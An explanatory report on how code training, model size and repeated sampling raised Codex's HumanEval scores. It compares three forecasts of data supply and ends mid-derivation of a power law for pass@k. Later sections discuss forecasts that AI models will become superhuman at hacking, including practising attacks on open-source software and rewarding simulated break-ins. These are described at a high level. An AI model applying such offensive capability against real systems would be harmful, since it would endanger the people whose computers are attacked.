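# How far more training code improves AI programming, and what follows for automated hacking

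## How Codex learned to write programs from public code

Large language models predict how a piece of text continues. Source code is text, so they can write programs the same way they write English. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, reports that these models now write a large share of new code.

OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, made Codex by taking language models that had learned from ordinary text and training them further on Python programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested the models on 164 small programming problems. The largest solved 28.8% of them with one attempt at each, and about 70% with a hundred attempts at each. GPT-3, OpenAI's general text model at the time, solved none. Descendants of Codex later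 powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type.

If public code produced that jump, more of it might produce another. This raises three separate questions: whether it would, whether enough code exists to find out, and whether a model that writes better programs also becomes better at breaking into computers. Chen and colleagues touched on the last question in a security analysis. Their experiment with Codex is a good place to begin because it was simple enough to show the effects of model size, training data and number of attempts.

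### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are usually a few characters long. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. A model's size is its number of parameters, and the largest Codex has 12 billion. During training, a program repeatedly takes a stretch of real text, checks what probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise those probabilities.

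Pretraining is the first stage of this process and uses a large amount of text of many kinds. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting parameters and continues training on narrower data.

Researchers usually measure progress by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11, and at 1 it is zero. Researchers compute the loss on text kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising.

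This procedure does not depend on whether a program works, yet it produces a system that can turn a description into a working function. A plausible explanation is that Python functions often open with a docstring, a short note in plain English that states what the function does, and the code follows. To predict that code well, a model must give high probability to code that fits the description. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022), who built a similar family of models at the software company Salesforce, suggest in *CodeGen* that this mixture of comments and code supplies the training signal, though they did not test this. They call the signal noisy and weak, since only some code has comments and some comments are wrong.

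### The Python that went into Codex

In May 2020 Chen and colleagues collected 179 gigabytes of Python code from 54 million public repositories, the project folders in which GitHub stores code. They took every unique Python file smaller than one megabyte. They then removed files that looked machine-generated, files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters, files with any line longer than 1,000 characters, and files with few letters or digits, which left 159 gigabytes.

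OpenAI trained Codex on this code for 100 billion tokens. GPT-3's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, suited English but represented code inefficiently, mostly because it used so many tokens for the runs of spaces that mark structure in Python. Adding tokens that each represent a whole run of spaces reduced the number needed to represent code by about 30%.

We can only estimate how many times the model went through the data. Nijkamp and colleagues used a similar token system, and their 217.3 gibibytes of Python came to 71.7 billion tokens. At that ratio, the Codex files hold a little under 50 billion tokens, so training made about two passes over them.

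Fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter model took about as much computation as its original training on text, so it was more extensive than the term "fine-tuning" suggests.

### The HumanEval test

To measure the result, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a docstring that describes what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest. Its answer counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, each of which runs the function on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. Problems have 7.7 tests on average.

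The problems were written by hand because the training data already contained answers to many existing ones. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Writing the problems by hand lowers the risk that a model merely recalls an answer, though the paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee every problem is new.

Some of the problems are about as hard as a simple interview question for programmers. One is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and a single attempt by the largest Codex passes with probability 0.9. For a function that sums the odd numbers at even positions in a list, the probability drops to 0.17. A third problem supplies a function that scrambles a string by rotating groups of three characters, and the task is to write the function that undoes the scrambling. A single attempt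 at this passes with probability 0.005.

A failed attempt can be very close to correct. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022), which translated HumanEval into 18 other programming languages, includes an example from Codex. The problem asks for the largest negative integer and the smallest positive integer in a list, with Python's "None" in place of either one if it doesn't exist. Codex's answer correctly separates the negative and positive numbers into two lists and sensibly replaces an empty list with "None". But its last line takes the maximum of the negatives and the minimum of the positives without checking for "None". When the input has no negative numbers, Python cannot take the maximum of "None", and the program crashes. The answer passes a test on a list that contains both kinds of number and fails two tests on lists without negatives.

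That example also shows why running the code matters. Earlier work mostly graded generated programs by their textual similarity to a reference solution, and an answer like this one would look nearly right. Chen and colleagues found that correct and incorrect Codex answers had heavily overlapping scores on BLEU, a standard similarity measure. A wrong program can still pass unit tests if they miss its mistake, but the tests measure what a user cares about, and a computer can run them on thousands of attempts. Any automatic test of this kind, for programs or anything else, can serve as a checker.

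HumanEval no longer separates strong models from weak ones because nearly every model now passes it. Kadam keeps even the extended version, HumanEval+, only as a link to older work. SWE-bench Verified, a much harder successor built on real repositories, has also stopped separating them. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 because of flawed tests and leaked answers (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026), and the best system reached 97% by September. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place, but later estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026).

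### Counting success over many attempts

A model's answer varies between attempts, so each score must be for a fixed number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the checker. Repeated sampling means making many independent attempts at one problem.

If a single attempt at a problem passes with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Because p is unknown, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples for each problem and counted the number c that passed.

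Using the observed rate c/n in place of p underestimates, on average, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The probability that all k fail, (1 − p)^k, falls steeply when p is near zero and then flattens out, so underestimating p raises it by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

The better method treats the 200 samples as a pool. Imagine drawing k of them at random without putting any back. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Of all these possible draws, C(n − c, k) contain nothing but failures, because they come entirely from the n − c samples that failed. One minus that fraction estimates the chance of at least one success:

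pass@k = the average, over all problems, of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k samples failed, every draw must contain a success and the expression equals 1.

This estimator is unbiased. Any particular k samples from the pool are independent attempts by the model, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of all possible choices of k samples in which every sample fails. Since each choice has the same probability of failing, the expected value of that share is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove the same result algebraically. The count c follows a binomial distribution, and writing the fraction's expected value as a sum over all values of c and simplifying gives (1 − p)^k.

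Suppose 2 of the 200 samples pass and k is 100. A draw of 100 samples fails only if it leaves out both correct ones. It leaves out the first with probability 100/200 and the second, given the first, with probability 99/199. The product is 0.249, so pass@100 for this problem is 0.751. The tempting formula gives 1 − 0.99^100, or 0.634, which is almost twelve percentage points lower.

The example also shows how pass@100 rewards rare successes. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts adds 0.01 to pass@1 and 0.75 to pass@100. Given a hundred attempts, the model would solve even the string-unscrambling problem, where it succeeds once in 200, about 39% of the time.

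### Temperature

Repeated attempts only help if they differ, and a setting called the temperature controls how much they do. To write an answer, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the chosen token added to the text. Before each pick, the standard method of applying a temperature T is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly.

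If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.8 raises the more likely one to 0.85, so the other still appears about one time in seven. A temperature of 0.2 raises it to 0.999, so the other almost never appears. Chen and colleagues also used top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens that together make up the last 5% of the probability.

The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Choosing the most likely token at each step usually works best when the model has only one attempt. Over a hundred attempts, near-identical answers would waste most of them, so it helps to try unusual approaches, which do no harm if they fail and another attempt succeeds.

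### Results by model size

Chen and colleagues trained Codex in eight sizes, the largest a thousand times the size of the smallest. The table gives the HumanEval results for these models and for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two models from outside OpenAI whose training text was about 8% code.

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
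| Codex | 25 million | 3.2% | 7.1% | 12.9% |
| Codex | 42 million | 5.1% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 679 million | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |

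For the largest model with a hundred attempts, "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports 72.3% in its detailed results and 70.2% in its abstract. The difference is too small to matter, and "about 70%" is a fair summary of both.

Every increase in model size raised the share of problems solved, whatever the number of attempts, and so did every increase in attempts. More attempts could therefore make up for a smaller model. The 300-million-parameter model solved 36.3% of problems with a hundred attempts, while a model 40 times its size solved 28.8% with one. This comparison favours the small model, however, because it assumes that a checker is available to pick out the right answer.

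The loss followed a tidier pattern than the pass rates. On Python files kept out of training, it fell as a power law in model size:

loss = (N / 59.2 million)^(−0.13)

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that convert tokens into the model's internal numbers. Under a power law, multiplying the model's size by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. With this exponent, a model ten times larger has a loss about 26% lower. Going from 85 million parameters to 12 billion lowers the loss from roughly 0.95 to 0.50. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from about 39% to 61%.

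Pass rates instead rose along an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Loss and pass rate improved together in this series, but a low loss does not ensure working programs. Cassano and colleagues compared programming languages and found no strong correlation between how well a model predicted code in a language and how often its programs in that language were correct.

All eight models learned from the same Python files, so the power law shows the effect of increasing model size but not the effect of training on more code.

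### What the code contributed

The evidence on training data comes from comparing Codex with models trained on less code or none. OpenAI's GPT models of similar size, which lacked Codex's training on Python, scored near 0% on HumanEval whether they had one attempt at each problem or a hundred. The extra attempts helped little because these models had almost no chance of success on any single attempt.

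GPT-Neo and GPT-J fall in between. Both learned from The Pile, an open collection of text from many sources, and its modest share of GitHub code was enough to raise their scores well above zero. Specialised training helped much more. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, performed about as well as the Codex model with 85 million, which is some 30 times smaller. GPT-J, with 6 billion, came near the Codex model with 300 million, which is 20 times smaller, but was clearly worse when given a hundred attempts at each problem.

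This comparison nearly isolates the effect of code, but different teams built the models using different training recipes. Nijkamp and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training each of their models in stages, first on The Pile, then on code in six programming languages, and then on Python alone. With one attempt per problem, their 2.7-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% of the problems after the first stage, 14.5% after the second and 23.7% after the third. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved 22.8%, 38.6% and 57.0%.

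Training on code made up for an even larger difference in model size here, if anything. A model with 350 million parameters scored 12.8% with one attempt after all three stages, while a model with 16.1 billion parameters, 46 times as many, scored 14.2% after training only on The Pile. Some of the gain may come from longer training of any kind, because each later stage added 150,000 training steps as well as new data. But longer training probably does not account for most of it, since the first stage was the longest and produced the weakest results.

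A later project at Meta found the same thing with stronger models. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) started with Llama 2, a general model already trained on 2 trillion tokens, 80 billion of them code. They trained it on 500 billion more, 85% of them code. With one attempt per problem, the 7-billion-parameter version's score on HumanEval rose from 12.2% to 33.5%, slightly above the 30.5% scored by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without the extra training. Across three research groups, specialised training on code improved results about as much as a tenfold to forty-fold increase in model size, at least on short problems like these.

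### Whether learning English first helped

Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting with a GPT model, because the problems come with descriptions in English and GPT had learned English. But models that began from random parameters ended up performing just as well. Starting from GPT did make training faster, so the researchers kept doing it. They suggest that the Python dataset was so large that it made the earlier training redundant.

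Another OpenAI study from the same year supports that guess. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of Python, some from scratch and some after pretraining on text. They then worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model would have needed to match a pretrained one. For a model with N parameters and D characters of Python, the answer was approximately

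extra Python = 19,000 × D^0.18 × N^0.38

When Python is scarce, pretraining on text gives a huge bonus. In one example from Hernandez and colleagues, a model had 40 million parameters and only 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining on text was worth about a thousand times that much Python. But the exponent on D is small, so the bonus grows far more slowly than the real Python and soon becomes a minor addition. For Codex, with some 159 billion characters and 12 billion parameters, the formula puts the bonus at about 8% more Python. That figure is only a rough indication, because they fitted the formula to cases where data was scarce and never used more than 22 billion characters of Python. In their experiments with plentiful Python, the smallest models ended up worse for having started with text. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. The pretrained parameters seem to become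 a bad starting point from which the model does not fully recover.

Code Llama, by contrast, found that starting from an existing language model helped. Rozière and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same mixture of data, one built on Llama 2 and one from scratch. The model trained from scratch ended its run at the loss the other had reached about halfway through, and the gap was still widening. The transfer formula cannot explain this, since Code Llama had over five times as much code as Codex and the formula would therefore predict an even smaller benefit.

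The most likely explanation is that GPT-3 and Llama 2 were different starting points. Llama 2 had already processed 80 billion tokens of code, nearly as many as the 100 billion in Codex's entire training, so "starting from a text model" partly meant starting from a code model. Its pretraining was also much longer than anything in the transfer experiments, which used 24 billion characters of text. And 15% of Code Llama's training mixture was ordinary language, some of it about programming, on which a model already trained on English will have a lower loss. So the Codex result probably shows only that, for a model trained on this much Python, general text like GPT-3's training data added little that the Python did not supply.

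### A smaller set of better examples

Most Python on GitHub looks nothing like a HumanEval problem. It includes configuration files, scripts, class definitions and files that store data. Chen and colleagues suspected that this mismatch reduced Codex's performance, so they assembled a second dataset of self-contained functions with descriptions and tests.

About 10,000 problems came from websites for programming contests and interview practice, and about 40,000 from open-source projects that run automatic tests whenever someone changes the code. The team ran those tests, recorded each function's inputs and outputs, and turned them into unit tests. The contest problems require clever algorithms, while the functions from real projects, which are mostly supporting code for command-line tools, require following instructions accurately.

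Some of these problems were bound to be faulty, with descriptions too vague to pin down the right answer. The team therefore had the 12-billion-parameter Codex attempt each problem 100 times and threw out every problem on which all 100 attempts failed. They accepted that this would also remove some sound problems that were too hard for the model. They then fine-tuned Codex on correct solutions to the remaining problems, for fewer than 10 billion tokens, and named the result Codex-S.

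The largest Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt, up from 28.8%. With a hundred attempts per problem, it produced at least one answer that passed the tests on 77.5% of them. Averaged over all model sizes, the gain was 6.5 percentage points with one attempt and 15.1 with a hundred. Choosing from the hundred answers without using the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, solved 44.5%.

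A tenth of the training or less thus raised the headline score by almost nine points. The new examples had passed tests, but they also had the same format as the exam (a signature, a docstring and a function body), so the experiment does not separate the effect of better code from that of more relevant code. Either way, the result is evidence against measuring training data only in gigabytes.

### What Codex could not do

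The first weakness Chen and colleagues list is that their models learn inefficiently. Codex was trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, a considerable part of all the public Python on GitHub and far more than any programmer sees in a career. Yet they expected a strong student who had finished an introductory computer science course to solve more of the problems than the largest Codex model did. They did not test any students, but few programmers would dispute this judgement. The inefficiency matters for any forecast based on Codex, because its training had already used much of the public Python on GitHub, and developers could not count on finding many times more there.

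Training a model to predict the next token also teaches it to continue a file the way it began, mistakes included. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it was clean. Instructing it to write correct code helped only slightly, and the gap widened as the models grew. A larger model of this kind could therefore be more capable but fall further short of its ability when given buggy code.

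Codex also missed details in its prompts. One prompt described a function that takes four numbers, x, y, z and w, adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex changed y and x correctly, but left w as it was and returned the product of only z and w. On programming competition problems, which require longer chains of reasoning, it failed to solve most even with a thousand attempts at each.

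The paper measures this more precisely with artificial problems built from 13 simple operations on text strings, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character. Each operation takes a single line of Python. Each docstring chained several operations together, and Codex passed only if it got the whole sequence right. The pass rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added operation. If it kept halving, a model that handled one operation correctly half the time would get a chain of ten right about once in a thousand attempts. A person who can carry out two of these operations in order can carry out ten, since the later ones are no harder.

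## Three views of what raises success rates, and where they disagree

Codex's scores rose with more training code, larger models, more attempts and a small set of tested examples. Forecasters weigh these causes differently, so they disagree about what will happen once developers have used most of the public code.

Most of the argument is between three views. The more-code view is that more code will keep making models more skilled, and that programmers will keep writing it. The shortage view is that models need more code than exists, so supply will soon limit them. The methods view is that how a model trains matters more than the amount of human-written code, because a computer can check programs automatically and a model can therefore make its own practice material. Few people hold any of these views in pure form. For example, the best-known shortage forecast also predicts that new methods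 will get round the shortage.

### More code, more skill

The more-code view starts from results like those for Codex and Code Llama, where extra training on code did as much as a large increase in model size. Another observation in its favour, from *AI in 2030*, a report by the research group Epoch AI, is that models do worse in some programming languages than in others, presumably because they had less code to learn from. If skill follows the amount of code, and people publish more every year, then a developer can improve a model without any new ideas by collecting the new code and training on it. Someone who holds this view should predict that the same kind of model, trained the same way on several times more code, will pass more tests.

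The weak point of this view is how fast people write code. According to Epoch AI, the datasets for general-purpose models recently grew 2.7-fold a year, or almost twentyfold in three years. Human programmers do not increase their output that fast, so the view also depends on a large reserve of uncollected code. The newsletter *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Outshines Pro, The Biggest GitHub Crawl Yet* reported a record automated download from GitHub, which is some sign of such a reserve. But the download shows only that earlier collections were incomplete, and is little evidence of how much remains. Models also now write much of the world's new code, so "the world keeps writing code" partly means that models do.

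### The forecast that data will run out

On the shortage view, more data helps, so running out of it would hurt. Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the main forecast, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" that uses up a finite resource. Elon Musk claimed that AI had already exhausted all human training data, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined rejects this framing in *No, AI hasn't run out of data*.

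Epoch AI's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The fuller version, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), compares the supply of public text written by people with the amount that the largest training runs use.

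For the supply, they begin with the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. Taking Google's index as a guide, they estimate 250 billion pages, with a 95% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The stock in year y is then

stock = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

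Here g is the yearly growth of the web's text, which they put between 0% and 10%. Multiplying the central figures gives about 440 trillion tokens for 2024. They also ran simulations that drew each quantity from its plausible range, which gave a median of 510 trillion and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. For an upper limit, they estimated how much text internet users upload and added it up over the years. This came to 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including platforms that search engines mostly cannot reach.

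One correction is that a lot of web text is junk. The researchers judge that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. The other is that a model can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same data left the loss almost as low as fresh data would have. With more repetition, the benefit of further training eventually fell to zero. By that standard, Codex lost little by making roughly two passes over its Python code.

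Villalobos and colleagues assume that repeating data can multiply the effective stock by up to five. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), an accompanying summary, estimates the effective stock after both corrections at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The simpler of the two methods for estimating demand for training data fits a trend to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, which grew 2.4-fold a year. The largest dataset held around 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4-fold growth a year, datasets would take about four years to grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, reaching that size in 2028.

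Their other method starts from computing power. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For a fixed number of operations C, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20 and C = 6D²/20. Solving for the data gives

D = √(20C/6)

The researchers expect the largest training run to reach about 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028. The formula gives roughly 410 trillion tokens for a run of that size, close to everything available. They weight the two methods equally and get an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for the year when a single training run uses the whole stock.

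Developers could get there sooner by overtraining, which means training a model on more than 20 tokens per parameter. A small overtrained model costs less to run than a larger one of similar ability. At five times the usual ratio, the same amount of computation uses about 2.2 (√5) times as much data, and the date moves up to 2027. At a hundred times the usual ratio, the date would have been 2025.

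These dates have already been revised, which is a reason to treat them with caution. The 2022 estimate put the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens, on the assumption that about half of such text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work even better, which made the high-quality stock five times larger, and the results on repetition extended it further. Within two years, the expected date for using it up moved from 2024 to 2028. Better ways of using text had in effect increased the supply, much as the methods view would suggest.

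The forecast also covers the plain text of web pages as a whole, with no separate estimate for code, so it cannot show when code will run short. It does not predict that progress will stop when data runs out. Developers could keep the data fixed and enlarge the model, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would allow up to a hundredfold increase in computation before the gains level off.

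By late 2026, a panel of experts assembled by Stanford University had concluded that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

### Practice that checks itself

The methods view depends on computers being able to check programs automatically, which they can't do for most text. A computer can run a function against its unit tests in a fraction of a second, so a model can attempt a problem many times, keep the answers that pass, and train on them. It can also write new problems and tests. In reinforcement learning on tests, the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards it whenever its result passes. People still have to supply some initial tasks, but not the trillions of tokens that pretraining uses.

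Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them. Epoch AI concludes that data will not run out, even though human-written text might by 2030. Villalobos and colleagues also consider generated data one of the most promising remedies for a shortage of human-written text, with programming among the areas where it has worked best.

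Some evidence suggests that methods have already made up for scarce text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of good internet text held progress back in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Outshines Pro, The Biggest GitHub Crawl Yet* reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned one of its smaller models again, without changing its architecture, and that it then overtook the company's larger flagship on independent tests. This example is only suggestive, because fine-tuning can bring in new data as well as a better method.

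Sceptics reply, with good reason, that a model that trains on its own answers can learn only from answers it was able to produce. In *Will scaling work?*, an imagined debate by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, the sceptic similarly argues that such training is good at drawing out abilities the model already had. Generated text can also become more uniform and less realistic when models train on it repeatedly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found that generated data still was not replacing real data in pretraining, although techniques applied after pretraining showed promise.

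So if the methods view is right, programming should keep improving even if the supply of human code stays flat, and skills that are easy to check should improve faster than those that are not.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In June 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, forecast that large models would be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics in 2030. GPT-4 had just surprised many people, he argued, because they predicted progress by taking the current state of the art and adding whatever improvement felt reasonable. He proposed measuring how fast models had improved, extending that rate forward, and adjusting for anything likely to speed it up or slow it down.

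Steinhardt had measurements for coding. GPT-4 outperformed a strong human baseline on new problems from the interview-practice site LeetCode. AlphaCode, from Google's DeepMind, matched the median competitor on Codeforces. On APPS, a harder set of problems, a newer system had raised the score from 7.8% to 25.5%. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the score to reach 80% by 2027, which he thought would exceed all but the very best humans.

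He had no such series of scores for hacking, so he inferred that it would improve with general coding ability. He added that models can search large bodies of code for flaws more widely and persistently than people can. It is also easy to check whether an attack works, so a model could practise on open-source software before it was used on anyone else's computer.

Steinhardt also considered the data shortage when he estimated how many copies of a 2030 model its developer could run. The number depends on the size of the dataset, because the computation that trains a model is enough to run it on about three times as many tokens as it trained on. Datasets would grow about 180-fold from GPT-3's if data stayed plentiful, but the 2022 shortage forecast implied only eightfold growth if high-quality text were a hard limit. Steinhardt thought developers would almost certainly find a use for lower-quality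 or generated data, so he settled much nearer the higher figure. He concluded that the copies could do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months, which is a large part of why he worried about attacks on many targets at once.

About half of the forecast period has passed, and the coding prediction looks good. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over* reports that the Stanford index recorded a rise on SWE-bench Verified from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a single year. On well-defined tasks with tests, models have come close to what he predicted, with more than three years left. The scores don't show whether models are superhuman at programming as a whole, because much of that work has no clear test.

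Steinhardt's hacking prediction has been right about the direction so far. AI systems have found serious security flaws in code, according to the Stanford panel whose findings Constantin reported, and searching code for flaws was one of the two abilities Steinhardt singled out. However, breaking into a defended network takes more than finding a flaw. Even if models become superhuman at hacking by 2030, he could be wrong about the cause, because developers might have trained them directly for security work.

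That possibility matters because, on a rival view, hacking needs its own knowledge and practice. Public code mostly shows finished programs, and rarely shows anyone exploring an unfamiliar network, working out how its administrators set it up, moving between machines without raising an alarm, and trying something else when an approach fails. Forethought distinguishes a lack of data from a lack of coverage, where the data leaves out a skill altogether. More code of the usual kind would not fix a lack of coverage. Steinhardt's own point about practising on open-source software fits this view rather well, since a model that needs such practice did not get its hacking skill from coding alone.

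### What would settle the disagreement

The three views differ partly over what repeated attempts show. Codex solved more than twice as many HumanEval problems with a hundred attempts per problem as with one. On the more-code view, the difference reflects skills the model has only partly learned, which more code should make reliable. On the methods view, it is a source of training material, because the checker can pick out the rare successes for the model to learn from. On the shortage view, it shows how inefficiently models learn, and more attempts cannot supply knowledge that the training data lacked. Problems that a model fails however often it tries could help settle the dispute. If training on its own successes eventually lets the model solve them, practice adds new ability. If that training only makes occasional successes more frequent, human-written data still limits what the model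 can do.

The more-code and shortage views both require loss to keep falling with more code, so evidence that it does would not decide between them. A shortage of code would not matter if extra code had stopped helping. On the methods view, progress could continue even if the loss on human code levelled off, as long as pass rates kept rising. Scaling experiments on code and AI companies' published training results are relevant evidence.

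The first two views depend most on how much code exists. The view that more code will raise success rates holds only if the stock is many times larger than what AI developers already use, or grows nearly as fast as their datasets. Those who expect a shortage think the largest training runs are within a few doublings of using all the available code. For the methods view, a rough count is enough, as long as there are plenty of real projects to build tasks from.

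The three views also disagree about whether generated code and test results can replace human code. On the methods view, they can wherever the checker is good. On the shortage view, they can delay the limit but not remove it, because a model's output mostly reflects what it learned from people. Someone who puts the most weight on human code would expect models trained largely on generated code to fall behind models trained on more human code.

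The views differ less clearly on hacking. If more code brings general skill, hacking ability should rise along with coding scores, whether or not developers want it to. If code runs short, both should improve more slowly, and hacking may slow sooner because records of real attacks are much scarcer than programs. If practice matters most, hacking should improve fastest where developers build simulated targets and reward successful break-ins. A company could then influence hacking ability by deciding how much of that training to do.

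## What many attempts at one problem add

Codex solved far more HumanEval problems with a hundred attempts than with one, and the three example problems from the test show where such a gain comes from. The largest Codex has these chances of passing at least once:

| Attempts | Add 1 to a list | Sum odd numbers | Unscramble a string | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 84% | 5% | 63% |
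| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 39% | 80% |

Most of the gain from the first ten attempts comes from the middle problem, and most of the gain from the next ninety comes from the hardest. These differences make the average success rate of single attempts a poor guide to how much repeated attempts help. Ten attempts succeed 63% of the time, whereas the 36% success rate of single attempts would imply 99% (1 − 0.64^10) if every problem were equally hard. The figure is lower because extra attempts are wasted on the easy problem and are rarely enough for the hard one.

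*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a larger example from 128 problems in MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, got 27% of them right on an average attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced a correct answer to 96% of them. They actually produced one for 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

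### How success grows with the number of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this growth with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, on contest programming, formal proofs and mathematics questions. Pass@k kept rising over the whole range, four orders of magnitude, and for most models and tasks it roughly followed the curve

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. With one attempt the formula gives exp(a), so a is the logarithm of the single-attempt success rate. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and pass@k approaches 1. The formula fits less closely than the scaling laws of training do, and some results on formal proofs clearly depart from it.

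The most practical of these experiments used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that each need a change to a single file. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, resolved 15.9% of them with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two stronger models, resolved 43%. This comparison makes repeated sampling look more useful than it would be in practice, because an issue counted as resolved if any of the 250 attempts passed the grading tests, and a programmer who has just received a bug report usually has no such tests.

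The two results for DeepSeek's model determine a and b, which are about −1.84 and −0.21. The curve then gives 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. If the curve held that far, resolving 70% of the issues would take about 2,500 attempts at each, and resolving 90% would take almost 900,000.

A few attempts can still be good value. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 for the whole set, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost $39 and resolved only 24% of the issues.

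### Why the curve flattens

If a single attempt at a problem passes with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, by a constant factor with each attempt. The average failure rate over many problems falls much more slowly. It follows a power law, falling by a constant factor each time the number of attempts doubles. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest problems.

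After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k and failed those whose p is well below 1/k. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. That share shrinks slowly as k grows if many problems have p close to zero.

To make this exact, let f(p) describe how the success chances are distributed over the problems. The average failure rate is then

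∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

For large k, only small values of p contribute much, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero f(p) is close to C × p^(r − 1), where C and r are positive constants. The integral then comes to

average failure rate ≈ C × Γ(r) × k^(−r)

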